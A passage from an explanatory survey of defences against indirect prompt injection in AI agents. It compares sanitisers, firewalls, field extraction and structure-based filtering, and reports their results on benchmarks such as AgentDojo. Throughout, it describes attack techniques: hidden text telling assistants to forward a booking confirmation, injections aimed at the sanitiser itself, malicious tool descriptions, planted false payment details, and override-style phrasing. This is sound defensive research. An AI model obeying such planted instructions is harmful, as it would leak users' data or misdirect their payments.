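On the hotel page, the white line is addressed to AI assistants, so CommandSans should delete it. The hotel's sentence is addressed to guests, so CommandSans should leave it in, and would do so even if the user had asked about breakfast.

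A bare command such as "send the file" doesn't specify who should carry it out. The labelling prompt includes an instruction for GPT-4 to pay special attention to such short commands, particularly near the end of a text. This can help catch attacks that don't mention an AI, but it could presumably also cause the last steps of a recipe to be deleted.

CommandSans also removes only the instruction. When Das and colleagues tested it on programming questions, it correctly removed the instructions but left the malicious code that came with them.

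### What each design has to recognise

The verdicts in the table come from applying the three criteria strictly to lines that might appear on the hotel page, assuming the user wants the cancellation deadline. Nobody has tested the verdicts on this page. In practice, PromptArmor also uses signs other than malice.

| Line on the page | Malice (PromptArmor) | Irrelevance to the task (DataFilter) | Address to an AI (CommandSans) |
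|---|---|---|---|
| White line telling AI assistants to forward the confirmation to an outside address | Delete | Delete | Delete |
| Hotel's sentence telling guests to forward the confirmation by 6 p.m. | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Hotel's notice telling guests to order breakfast by 9 p.m. | Keep | Delete | Keep |
| Hotel's notice forbidding AI systems to reuse its photographs | Keep | Delete | Delete |
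| Planted line telling guests who cancel to use a new, false address | Delete, if the model can tell | Keep | Keep |
| Planted false deadline | Delete, if the model can tell | Keep | Keep |

Malice is the only criterion that covers the last two lines, but it is also the hardest to apply, because a sanitiser that reads only the page can't check who owns an address or whether a deadline is real.

Relevance is easier to judge, but it depends on the user's request, and some requests provide very little basis for judging it. If the user asks the agent to do everything on her to-do list, an item added by an attacker is as relevant as the others.

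A model can judge whether text addresses an AI without knowing the user's request or guessing anyone's intentions. This criterion also covers many of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web, including the thousands that forbid the reuse of personal or copyrighted material. Deleting those would rarely hurt a user's task, although the site's owner might object. However, an attacker can evade the criterion by not addressing the AI. The false address in the table is worded as advice to guests, and an agent that acts for a guest may well follow it. When experts attacked CommandSans in a test, one attack succeeded by presenting its demand as a third party's compliance rules.

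### Can the sanitiser itself be instructed?

PromptArmor and DataFilter both use generative models, which generate text and are trained to follow instructions. An attacker can therefore write instructions for the sanitiser as well as the agent. This is called a second-order injection, and it is meant to make the sanitiser include the attack in the output that the agent reads.

Das and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a sanitiser, using the labelling prompt that had produced their training data. They wrote an e-mail that told anyone looking for instructions to skip any text between two invented tags, and put the real instruction between those tags. GPT-4 returned the e-mail unchanged, with no instructions marked. They conclude that prompting another LLM is not a safe way to build a sanitiser.

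Shi and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion. In their tests, an agent running on GPT-4.1 with no defence carried out 55% of the attacks on AgentDojo, but the same model detected almost all of them when asked whether the text contained an injection. A model can evidently be good at detecting injections even if it is easy to hijack as an agent. But those attacks were written to fool an agent, so we can't infer much from them about attacks written to fool the sanitiser, which are the ones that worried Das and colleagues.

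How much damage a hijacked sanitiser can do depends on what it can output. PromptArmor's model can mark an injected page as clean, or quote a legitimate sentence so that the code deletes it. It can't add anything to the page, because the code only deletes. But a guest who can write only a review might still get the sanitiser to delete the hotel's deadline.

A hijacked DataFilter can do more, since it writes the whole text that the agent will read. It could change the deadline or write an instruction that was never on the page in that form. Ordinary code could rule out additions by checking that the output is the original text with some parts missing. Wang and colleagues do not describe such a check. They did write attacks that address the filter directly and present the injection as the clean data. These mostly failed, but much stronger attacks produced by an automatic search got through.

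#### Sanitisers that do not write

The encoder in CommandSans can only label each token, so it cannot obey a request to skip a passage. Das and colleagues deliberately chose a small model that is just capable enough to recognise instructions. It can still make mistakes. In the experts' test, for instance, the first version missed instructions with hyphens and full stops inside the words. But an attacker has to find wording that causes such mistakes by trial and error, whereas they can simply tell a generative model what to do.

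A sanitiser can also judge relevance without generating text. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, use a model for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Their system, SONAR, compares the sentences on a page with the user's request and with each other. It removes sentences that clash with the request, along with closely related neighbours, so that a long injection is deleted as a block. Datta and colleagues class PromptArmor and DataFilter as generative sanitisers and make the same objection to them as Das and colleagues. They add that such sanitisers are slow and that attackers can tune an injection until it gets through. Attackers can also tune injections to manipulate SONAR's scores, and the researchers test it against attacks designed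 to do this.

*SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a sanitiser that uses fixed rules instead of a model. Some of the rules remove forged conversation markers and text that speaks to the agent about its task. Another removes claims that a payee's account has changed, along with the new account details. That rule is unusual because it catches one common kind of false fact that the three main designs would probably leave in place. An injection can't change what a rule does, but rules only cover what their author thought of. One rule looks for the wrapper that a benchmark puts around its own injections, which must help in that benchmark but can't be much use on a real website, such as a hotel's.

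#### Reading the agent's attention

*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses the attention scores of the model being protected as evidence of injection. These scores record how strongly the model draws on each earlier token when it writes a new one. An injected instruction that is influencing the answer should leave a distinctive pattern in them.

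Rennervate lets the model begin its answer and records the attention from the first 32 tokens of the answer back to every token of the untrusted text. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so this gives 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 numbers for each token of the text. A detector with fewer than a million parameters learns which of these numbers matter and uses them to label the token as injected or not. The system then averages the labels over five neighbouring tokens to smooth out isolated errors, and removes the tokens that still count as injected.

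The detector responds to a sentence's effect on the model as well as its wording, so it may still catch an instruction that looks harmless. But the method needs access to the model's internal scores, which companies generally do not provide when they offer a model only through an online service. The model must also read the raw page and begin to answer before the system can clean the page. If the model is an agent with tools, the software would have to hold back any tool call in those first 32 tokens, or run the check on a copy of the model that has no tools.

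## How does a model rewrite or extract content instead of deleting from it?

A deleting sanitiser passes on everything it doesn't recognise as an attack. Other sanitisers write new text for the agent, which for the hotel page could be a copy of the terms without the white line, or only the cancellation deadline. Shorter text leaves less room for an injected instruction, but it also gives the agent less information from the page.

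### Writing the whole text again

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, place two models between an agent and its tools. They call them firewalls, after the software that filters traffic in and out of a network. The Tool-Input Firewall, or Minimizer, filters what the agent sends to a tool. The Tool-Output Firewall, or Sanitizer, filters what comes back. Both are off-the-shelf models with a prompt and no further training. Each tool call runs in this order:

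1. The agent writes a tool call with its arguments, such as a recipient and a message.
2. The Minimizer receives the arguments, the user's task and the tool's description, and removes private information that the tool doesn't need.
3. Ordinary software runs the tool with the remaining arguments.
4. The Sanitizer receives the tool's output and the user's task, and writes the output again without any injection it finds.
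5. The agent receives the new version and either makes another call or answers the user.

If the agent obeyed the white line despite the Sanitizer, the Minimizer might still remove the booking details from the e-mail, because the agent doesn't need to send them to anyone to find a deadline.

The Sanitizer's reply has three fields. `reasoning` is a short explanation of what the model removed and why, `was_safe` is true or false, and `sanitized_output` is the new text. Only the new text goes to the agent. If a developer forwarded the whole reply by mistake, the agent would also read the explanation, which may well quote the attack.

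Like DataFilter, the Sanitizer uses relevance to decide what to remove. Its prompt is to remove any injection that would have the agent do something unrelated to the user's task, so it also has difficulty with injections that look relevant to that task.

Unlike PromptArmor, the Sanitizer doesn't have to quote the injection exactly so that code can find it on the page. Bhagwatkar and colleagues think that this, together with the explanation the model has to write, is why it held up better than PromptArmor against disguised attacks. (It also stopped nearly all the attacks in the standard tests.)

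The disadvantage, as with DataFilter, is that the sanitiser writes every word the agent reads, so it could change 6 p.m. to 8 p.m. by mistake or because an attacker told it to. Code that rejected any wording that wasn't in the original would also reject accurate paraphrases. The software could avoid the problem on pages the model has marked as safe by passing on the original, but the published algorithm always gives the agent the new version.

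### Removing commands from tool descriptions

An agent chooses its tools partly by reading a short description of each one. A malicious supplier can write in its tool's description that the agent must call that tool before any other. *VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed to defend against such attacks and against false results and error messages from tools. Its Perception Sanitizer cleans the text. Other parts work out limits from the user's request, propose actions and check them before any runs.

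Lin and colleagues describe the cleaning as a rewrite that keeps a description's factual content and removes its force as a command. Their prompt, however, tells the model to delete whole sentences. The model keeps the sentences that explain what the tool does, along with the documentation of its inputs and outputs. It deletes any sentence that contains one of the following:

- an obligation, command, recommendation or prohibition
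- a claim that something is locked, broken or available only through this tool
- urgency, or a threat about what will happen otherwise
- a specific value for the agent to use
- a procedure with several steps

The model removes a sentence if it contains even one "must", and it should delete whatever it is unsure about. The prompt doesn't include the user's task.

These rules suit tool descriptions because a supplier can explain what a tool does without giving orders. On the hotel page, they would remove the white line, but they would also remove the hotel's own sentence, "To cancel, forward your booking confirmation…", along with the deadline.

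The Perception Sanitizer contributes to VIGIL's security. In tests with Alibaba's Qwen3-max as the agent, removing it raised the success rate from 8.1% to 24.2% for attacks through tool descriptions and results, and from 0.3% to 12.3% for ordinary injections from AgentDojo.

Attacks that rely on advertising got past the complete system more often than the other four kinds of tool attack that Lin and colleagues tried. In one example, a tool is described as able to read, check and pay a bill in a single click, but it also transfers a hidden 5% fee to the attacker. Such attacks succeeded in 24% of cases with Qwen3-max and 38% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 16% and 23% for explicit commands in tool descriptions. An advertisement can consist entirely of statements, so a rule against commands may remove very little of it.

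### Answering one question

With extraction, the sanitiser leaves out everything except what it copies into its answer. The software might give it the hotel page and the question "What is the cancellation deadline?", and the sanitiser should reply "6 p.m. on the day before arrival". It doesn't have to find the white line or decide whether the notice about ordering breakfast is an instruction, because neither answers the question.

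Extracting content makes an accidental leak less likely than deleting from it, because the sanitiser would have to write the injection out rather than just miss it. The sanitiser can still follow the injected instruction, though, and add a second sentence to its answer. Limiting the answer's length helps a little, but a short instruction can still fit.

### Typed fields

In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) have the model fill in fields. They observe that tools usually return more than the agent needs. An agent looking for someone's e-mail address may call a contacts tool that also returns a phone number, a postal address, a description and comments, and an attacker can hide an instruction in this extra data. The data the agent needs usually has a recognisable format, and often a plausible range. An age, for example, should be a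 number between 0 and 120.

The ParseData method uses the model twice for each tool call. Before the call, the model receives the tool's definition and the arguments, and lists the data it expects to get back, with the type, format and any limits. For the hotel page, the list might contain one entry, a deadline given as a date and time. After the call, the model receives the page and the list, and fills in the value. The prompt tells it to ignore any instructions on the page, add no comments, and write "None" if it can't find a value. The agent receives the completed list instead of the page.

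The list of fields is fixed before the model reads the page, so the page's author cannot add one. If the model chose the fields after reading the page, the author could use the white line to request one called "urgent message to the assistant".

A developer can also write the fields in advance. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) is about agents that deal with other agents on a user's behalf. According to Bhagwatkar and colleagues, one firewall in this design converts incoming data into a schema made for the task. Another reduces the user's own data before the assistant receives it, and might, for example, replace a home address with a less exact location.

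For a hotel booking, a schema of this kind could have fields for the price, room type and cancellation deadline. If the hotel's agent sent a message urging the user's agent to reveal her budget, the schema would have no field for it. However, someone has to write a schema for every kind of task. Bhagwatkar and colleagues chose free rewriting partly to avoid this work.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a stricter rule that applies to all tasks. The agent that reads untrusted content may send the acting agent only values of a few approved types, such as integers and true/false values, and never free text.

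### Tasks that need the whole text

Extracting fields doesn't help if the user wants a summary of a long e-mail, because the agent needs the whole text. Yu, Cheng and Liu add a second module, CheckTool, for this case. The software gives the e-mail to a model and checks whether the model requests a tool call. If it doesn't, the e-mail goes to the agent unchanged. If it does, the software can reject the e-mail, or tell the model which call the text triggered and ask it to remove the words that triggered it.

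CheckTool tests text by its effect on a model, much as Rennervate does by reading attention scores. For the test to work, the model must be able to request tools, but the software must not carry out the requests, so the text can do no damage during the test.

The test can be wrong in both directions. A genuine to-do list may trigger a tool call, and CheckTool would then remove the items the user wanted done. An injection might also trigger no tool call in the test but take effect later, when the agent reads it with the user's request. Yu and colleagues don't describe testing the text again after the model cleans it.

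### Results for ParseData and CheckTool

Yu and colleagues tested both modules on AgentDojo with three open models. The table gives benign utility on 97 tasks and the attack success rate for the strongest of their three attacks, in which the planted text imitates a message from the user. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | gpt-oss-120b: utility | Attacks | Llama 3.1 70B: utility | Attacks | Qwen3-32B: utility | Attacks |
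|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 26.5 | 49.5 | 22.2 | 83.5 | 29.8 |
| ParseData | 54.6 | 4.5 | 38.1 | 1.7 | 63.9 | 2.0 |
| CheckTool | 53.6 | 2.4 | 33.0 | 2.3 | 42.3 | 2.1 |
| ParseData, then CheckTool | 48.5 | 0.5 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 45.4 | 0.1 |
| CheckTool, then ParseData | 44.3 | 0.3 | 27.8 | 0.2 | 37.1 | 0.0 |

Running ParseData followed by CheckTool stopped almost every attack, but Qwen3-32B then completed only 44 of the 97 tasks, compared with 81 without a defence.

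Under attack, all three models completed fewer user tasks with this combination than with no defence, although Yu and colleagues call its utility under attack competitive. Qwen3-32B completed 47% of tasks with the combination and 66% without any defence. Yu and colleagues also measure risk by dividing the attack success rate by the utility under attack. When hardly any attacks succeed, this ratio is close to zero even if the agent fails most of its tasks, so it doesn't reflect the method's main drawback, which is the drop in completed tasks.

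A tool filter, which is a much simpler defence, did fairly well in the same tests. Before the agent reads anything, a model picks the tools that the task needs, and the software disables the others. With gpt-oss-120b, this gave a benign utility of 65% and an attack success rate of 5.7%. ParseData alone let slightly fewer attacks succeed (4.5%), but its benign utility was ten percentage points lower. The case for parsing is stronger with the other two models, where it allowed at most a third as many successful attacks as the tool filter, again with lower utility.

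Some of the losses come from asking the model to predict what it will need. Giving ParseData the whole conversation raised Qwen3-32B's benign utility from 64% to 72% but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 38% to 26%, apparently because the extra text confused the weaker model. CheckTool instead caused problems for Qwen3-32B, which reasons at length and often mistook ordinary data for a trigger and removed it. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may lose less.

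The low attack rates also don't cover attacks that only replace a value, like the one on Bob's address in the meeting notes. Yu and colleagues point out that their defence doesn't stop these, since a false payee address has the right format. AgentDojo mainly tests whether an attacker can make the agent use a tool that the task didn't call for, so its results provide little evidence about these attacks.

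### How much fits into a narrow answer

A small field limits how much information an attacker can pass through the sanitiser. If the sanitiser can return only N different answers, an attacker who controls it completely can only choose one of those N. Each answer therefore carries at most log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is a choice between two options.

| Permitted answer | Possible answers | Maximum information |
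|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| A date within one year | 365 | about 8.5 bits |
| A date within one year and a full hour | 8,760 | about 13 bits |
| 200 characters of free text (26 letters and the space) | 27²⁰⁰ | about 950 bits |

The last figure is 200 × log₂ 27, or 200 × 4.75. It is an upper limit, since most strings of 200 letters are nonsense. But 200 characters is enough for two or three sentences of plain English, so it can hold an instruction to forward a booking confirmation, which a date cannot.

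Having few possible answers also makes testing much easier. Testing can't show that free text meets Dongol's condition, that no output may count as an order to the agent. But a tester can give the agent both answers from a yes/no field, or even each of 365 possible dates. These tests would still cover only the surrounding conversations that the tester tried, because an agent's reaction to a date depends on the rest of its context.

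The bits an attacker controls add up across fields and calls. If an agent asks a yes/no question about each of 100 messages, an attacker who wrote all of them controls up to 100 bits. A whole-number field needs an upper limit to be narrow, because a 287-digit number can encode any of those 200-character texts. An agent seems very unlikely to decode such a number and obey it by accident, but there is no reason to allow a room price that long.

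#### One bit can be enough

Counting bits shows how many options the attacker has, but not how much harm each can do. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the hotel's deposit today if it is refundable, and the sanitiser reads the terms and returns yes or no. If a false statement on the page or a hijacked sanitiser turns a no into a yes, the agent pays a deposit the user can't get back. This happens even though the attacker controls only one bit, the answer has the right type, and the agent follows the user's instruction exactly.

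A designer therefore has to consider what harm an attacker could do by choosing the value of each field. At worst, a false opening time for the hotel's pool sends the user there when it is closed, while a false account number loses her the whole payment. Enforcing a strict format or passing the account number by reference doesn't ensure that it is correct. The agent has to get the number from another source, such as the user's list of approved recipients, or ask her.

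### Checking the fields with code

In the prompts for ParseData, the model is responsible for both extracting the value and respecting its format. If the white line persuades the model to write a sentence in the deadline field, nothing in those prompts keeps the sentence from the agent. Ordinary code can check the field without being open to persuasion. In Python, the check might look like this:

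```
try:
    deadline = datetime.strptime(answer, "%Y-%m-%d %H:%M")
    valid = now <= deadline <= arrival
except ValueError:
    valid = False
result = deadline.isoformat() if valid else "No valid deadline found"
```

The second line parses the answer as a date and time, and fails if it contains anything else. The third checks that the deadline falls between now and the user's arrival. If she arrives in 30 days, this cuts the possible dates from 365 to about 30, or from 8.5 bits to about 5. The last line writes the date from the stored value, so the agent never receives text the model wrote.

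When the check fails, the code above replaces Python's error message with a fixed sentence. Python's message for a bad date includes the text it couldn't read, and agent software often pastes errors into the agent's context, so the rejected text could otherwise still reach the agent.

Such a check achieves little when the format is loose. The part of an e-mail address before the @ sign can have up to 64 characters, which is enough for a short instruction with hyphens between the words. Almost any text is valid as a person's name or a document title. It is safer to keep values like these out of the agent's context and pass them by reference.

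### Selecting parts of a page by structure

An agent that clicks through a website needs to see the buttons and links, which a few extracted fields can't replace. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the University of California, Berkeley, that leaves the page's wording unchanged. The system decides which parts of the page the agent can see and which it can use, based mostly on the page's structure.

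A browser stores a page as a tree, in which sections contain boxes and boxes contain text and buttons. Every button thus has a path, the chain of elements leading to it from the top of the tree. Developers often give elements on this path names such as "review-card", or put a heading such as "Reviews" before user-written text.

Prismata uses language models for three decisions:

1. A policy model receives only the user's task and decides which sources of content it requires. The possible sources are the site's developers, its users, businesses that sell through the site, and outsiders such as advertisers.
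2. A labelling model works down the tree and decides who wrote each element. It sees the element and everything above it, but nothing below or beside it. When it reaches a box named "guest-reviews", it marks everything inside as user content without looking at the reviews. No element can receive more trust than the one that contains it.
3. A third model, the action gate, looks at each button, link and form field. It sees the user's task and the path to that one element, and decides whether the task requires it.

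Ordinary code then enforces the decisions. It removes the parts that the task doesn't need and makes other parts read-only. It also rejects any attempt to click something outside the task. For an element e, the agent's permission is

permission(e) = min(gate(e), label(e))

so the stricter of the two models always wins. To gain access to a forbidden button, an attacker has to mislead both.

Suppose a guest has hidden the white line in a review on the hotel's page. Finding the cancellation deadline requires only the hotel's own text, so the code removes the reviews and neither the labelling model nor the agent reads them. If the hotel itself planted the line in its terms, Prismata would treat it as developer content and leave it in. Villa and colleagues assume the site is honest and the attacker is someone who can post on it. If the user asks which room previous guests liked best, the reviews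 stay on the page word for word, so the white line reaches the agent. The agent may try to obey it but can't use any button the task doesn't require.

#### How often the models see the attacker's text

The design works best when the path to a button contains nothing an outsider wrote. To find out how often this is true, Villa and colleagues collected 5,664 pages from popular websites and recorded browsing tasks. Language models marked the untrusted content and found 90,408 paths leading to it. Only 1,086 of these (1.2%) continued to something an agent could click or fill in. In all but 94 of those, a heading or name signalled the untrusted content before the labelling model would reach it.

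Villa and colleagues therefore put the remaining risk at about 0.1% of the paths. They reduce this to 0.017%, or 15 cases, by excluding 79 ordinary links, since following a link on a well-built site shouldn't change anything. But most of the 90,408 paths end in plain text, so they could not have exposed a button to this problem. Of the 1,086 that could, 8.7% have no warning. An attacker can also look for the sites where the problem occurs.

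#### Test results

Villa and colleagues tested Prismata on WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of a shop, a forum and other kinds of site, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini as the agent. They planted three kinds of pop-up and counted an attack as successful if the agent interacted with the planted content. On average, Prismata cut the attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. Under attack, the agent completed 23.0% of its tasks with Prismata and 4.5% without it. When there was no attack, Prismata reduced the share of tasks completed from 29.9% to 26.6%, a much smaller loss than ParseData and CheckTool caused, although the benchmarks are different. Running the models for a set of 20 tasks cost $1.62 with Prismata, up from $1.11, assuming the software reuses earlier labels where it can.

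Pop-ups are probably an easy case for Prismata. They imitate advertising, which hardly any task requires, so the code can remove them unread. Instructions hidden in reviews that the agent has to read would be a harder test. Villa and colleagues also tested Prismata on WASP, a benchmark whose attacks include trying to change the user's e-mail address through the site's own settings. Prismata blocked every attack, but only one in 21 had succeeded without it, so there was very little room for improvement.

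In a separate check, a security expert spent about an hour per page labelling 20 pages by hand. Villa and colleagues compared six models with the expert, and for each model, more than 93% of the elements it let through were ones the expert would also have let through. They point out that an average like this can hide a single mistake on an important button.

Prismata doesn't protect against fake reviews that make the agent prefer one product to another, because reading reviews and choosing a product are both part of the task. Villa and colleagues also expect some tasks to need every kind of content on a page and full use of its buttons. For these they suggest handing the risky work to a separate, quarantined web agent, which Prismata doesn't yet include.

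## How far do sanitisers cut attacks in standard tests?

In the most widely used test, undefended agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 carry out between a third and three fifths of the attacks. With a good sanitiser in front of them, they carry out between none and about 4%. These tests use fixed attacks, which means that the wording of the injections doesn't change in response to the sanitiser. (Attackers who adapt to the sanitiser do much better.)

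### What AgentDojo measures

Most of these results come from AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates a bank account, a Slack chat workspace, a travel service and an office with e-mail, a calendar and files. Each environment has its own tools and data. A user might ask the agent to pay a bill or schedule a meeting. Shi and colleagues count 97 of these user tasks, with 16 for the bank, 21 for Slack, 20 for travel and 40 for the office.

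An injection task is the attacker's goal, such as getting the agent to send out private data. Each test case combines one user task with one injection task and plants the injection in data the agent is likely to read while working for the user. When the agent finishes, code compares the environment's final state with the state each task should produce. It scores the two tasks separately, so one run can count as a success on both. Shi and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent carries out every step.

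Their version has 629 test cases, while Wang and colleagues used one with 949. The larger version probably added eight injection tasks, which would give 320 more cases when each is paired with the 40 office tasks.

The wording of an injection strongly affects how often it succeeds. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o without a defence, a bare instruction succeeded in 3.1% of cases, and adding a demand to ignore previous instructions barely changed this (3.2%). Important Instructions, which imitates an urgent message from the user, succeeded in 42.2%, and Tool Knowledge, which adds details such as the user's name and the tool to call, in 42.5%. Most published results come from tests that use one or both of these stronger attacks.

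### Results on AgentDojo

The table gives attack success and utility under attack without and with a sanitiser. All figures are percentages.

| Tested by | Acting agent | Sanitiser | Attack success | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 54.5 → 0.0 | 64.3 → 72.0 |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | PromptArmor with o4-mini | 54.5 → 0.1 | 64.3 → 76.4 |
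| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 54.5 → 0.5 | 64.3 → 68.7 |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 54.5 → 6.8 | 64.3 → 51.4 |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | GPT-4o | Sanitizer | 57.7 → 0.0 | 50.0 → 69.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | DataFilter | 42.5 → 0.0 | 45.8 → 72.4 |
| Das and colleagues | GPT-4o | CommandSans\* | 34.7 → 3.5 | 46.9 → 63.8 |
| Das and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | CommandSans\* | 16.0 → 0.8 | 64.6 → 59.0 |
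| Das and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | CommandSans\* | 5.0 → 0.7 | 82.1 → 79.0 |

CommandSans\* is the version trained with extra synthetic tool outputs. With the basic version, 5.8% of attacks succeeded on GPT-4o, 2.5% on Gemini and 1.2% on Claude.

All four designs cut attack success sharply and, with GPT-4o as the agent, also raised utility under attack. An agent that never reads the planted instruction is less likely to abandon the user's task for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely obeyed the injections even without a sanitiser, so sanitising could help little, and its utility under attack fell slightly. PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 also lowered utility, probably because GPT-3.5 raised many false alarms and deleted harmless text.

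Attacks could still succeed even when the measured success rate is 0.0%. If none of 949 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 0.3%. But the cases in AgentDojo are far from independent, since they reuse the same few templates. The calculation also doesn't apply to attacks of a different kind.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tested a detector, which cut attack success with GPT-4o from 57.7% to 8.0% but reduced utility under attack from 50.0% to 21.1%. No attack succeeded against the detector that Das and colleagues tested, but the agent completed only 7.8% of the user tasks because the system stops the agent whenever the detector finds an injection.

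Bhagwatkar and colleagues list an attack success rate of 0.0% and a utility under attack of 54.5% for CaMeL. They copied these figures from earlier work because they couldn't fully reproduce the results. CaMeL's utility is well below the Sanitizer's 69.2%, but the two figures come from different sets of runs. Their zero attack success rates also aren't equivalent, because CaMeL enforces its policies with code, while the Sanitizer's result shows only that it caught the injections in this test.

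### Why figures from different papers can't be ranked

The table doesn't establish that the Sanitizer, at 0.0%, is better than CommandSans\*, at 3.5%, because the tests differed even without a sanitiser. Although the model, benchmark and attack have the same names in all three papers, undefended GPT-4o carried out 34.7% of the Important Instructions attacks in Das and colleagues' tests, 42.2% in Wang and colleagues' and 57.7% in Bhagwatkar and colleagues'.

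Several differences could contribute to this gap. Wang and colleagues used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, while Bhagwatkar and colleagues used the August version. Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's answers varied between runs even at a temperature of 0, which is meant to remove randomness.

The overall attack success rate also depends on how researchers average results across environments. In a set of Tool Knowledge runs by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, GPT-4o carried out 60.6% of the attacks in the Slack environment but only 11.6% in the office environment. Their overall figure of 34.2% is the plain average of the four environments. Weighting each environment by its number of user tasks would give about 30%.

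That 34.2% is hard to reconcile with the 57.7% in the same paper's main comparison. The main comparison used the Important Instructions attack instead of Tool Knowledge, but the two were almost equally successful in Wang and colleagues' tests, so the choice of attack is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 percentage points.

Shi and colleagues also scored attacks differently. They tried four attacks and counted an attacker's goal as achieved if any of them worked. If each attack achieved 20% of the goals and no two achieved the same one, the average success rate would be 20%, but the combined rate would be 80%. The 54.5% for undefended GPT-4.1 is a combined rate, so it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 is easier to hijack than GPT-4o. This scoring also makes PromptArmor's low scores more impressive, because the sanitiser had to stop all four attacks.

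Copying figures between papers can add further errors. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' comparison of defences for GPT-4o lists PromptArmor with an attack success rate of 0.47% and a utility under attack of 68.68%. These figures come from Shi and colleagues' test of a pipeline with GPT-4o as the sanitiser and GPT-4.1 as the agent, so they don't describe a GPT-4o agent.

### Comparing defences in the same test

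Comparisons are safer when one team ran all the methods under the same conditions, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-4o as the agent. Their comparison includes spotlighting, which puts markers around untrusted text, and sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after that text. The figures are again percentages.

| Defence | Attack success, Important Instructions | Attack success, Tool Knowledge | Utility under attack, Tool Knowledge |
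|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 |
| DataSentinel (detector) | 36.7 | 36.6 | 41.9 |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 25.9 | 35.7 | 38.7 |
| Spotlighting | 32.1 | 30.9 | 55.1 |
| Sandwiching | 21.8 | 18.9 | 69.3 |
| Tool filter | 6.9 | 6.4 | 65.9 |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 67.7 |
| DataFilter | 0.2 | 0.0 | 72.4 |

Both sanitisers stopped far more attacks than the detectors or the changes to the prompt. The tool filter, which disables unneeded tools, came closest to them.

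The difference between the two sanitisers is too small to mean much. DataFilter's rate was 2.3 percentage points lower against Important Instructions, or about 22 of 949 cases, but PromptArmor's was lower against bare instructions (0.0% versus 1.2%). Wang and colleagues also designed DataFilter, and their rebuilt PromptArmor may not match the original.

### Results on other benchmarks

#### InjecAgent

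InjecAgent gives the agent a prewritten tool output that contains an injection, rather than simulating a whole environment, and checks whether the agent makes the harmful call. Its 1,054 cases are split between direct harm to the user and data theft. The "enhanced" version adds an emphatic demand to ignore all previous instructions.

Wang and colleagues found that undefended GPT-4o carried out 34.4% of the attacks in the basic version. PromptArmor reduced this to 11.2% and DataFilter to 2.0%. In the enhanced version, PromptArmor reduced the rate from 38.6% to 10.0%, and DataFilter reduced it to zero.

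In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tests, undefended GPT-4o carried out only 8.3% of the basic attacks and 3.8% of the enhanced ones. The Sanitizer cut these rates to 0.3% and 0.0%, but this is weak evidence that it works, because few attacks succeeded without it. The results with Llama 3.3 70B are stronger evidence. Without a defence, that model carried out 69.3% of the basic attacks and 93.0% of the enhanced ones, and the Sanitizer cut these rates to 3.0% and 1.1%.

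Some of the remaining attacks in InjecAgent are hard to recognise because they look like ordinary content. In one case, the user asks the agent to read the latest e-mail about a project, and the e-mail asks for an emergency vehicle to get priority at certain junctions. Even a person might not recognise that as an attack without more context.

Das and colleagues tested the enhanced attacks on GPT-4, an older model. CommandSans\* cut the attack success rate from 46.4% to 4.6%, while the basic version cut it only to 29.1%.

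#### SEP

SEP tests whether a model obeys an instruction inside data or processes it as part of the data. The injection is usually a harmless question or request with a known answer, and the attack counts as successful if that answer appears in the model's output.

A sanitiser that relies on signs of malice can miss harmless injections. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B followed 71.4% of plain injections without a defence and 21.9% with PromptArmor. PromptArmor did worst on injections that imitate several finished exchanges before the real instruction, 58.5% of which succeeded. With DataFilter, the two rates were 2.4% and 3.9%. Its advantage isn't surprising, since its training examples also consist of ordinary requests inserted into unrelated text.

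Wang and colleagues report that DataFilter cuts the average attack success rate with GPT-4o from 39% to 2.2% across AgentDojo, InjecAgent and SEP, using the attack that worked best on each benchmark. PromptArmor cuts it to 5.9%. Most of the difference between the two sanitisers comes from InjecAgent.

Das and colleagues also used SEP, with a GPT model from OpenAI, and found that CommandSans\* cut the success rate from 68.3% to 5.7%.

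#### BIPIA

BIPIA plants instructions at different points in e-mails, tables, news articles and programming questions, and avoids stock phrases about ignoring earlier instructions. In Das and colleagues' tests, undefended GPT-4o followed 57.1% of the planted instructions. The basic CommandSans reduced this to 13.8%, but CommandSans\* reduced it only to 26.5%.

The extra training that improved CommandSans\* on AgentDojo therefore seems to have made it worse here, especially on questions about tables, where 45% of attacks succeeded, compared with 11% for the basic version. A developer who looked only at AgentDojo would pick CommandSans\*, which might be the wrong choice for an agent that mostly reads tables.

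#### Agent Security Bench

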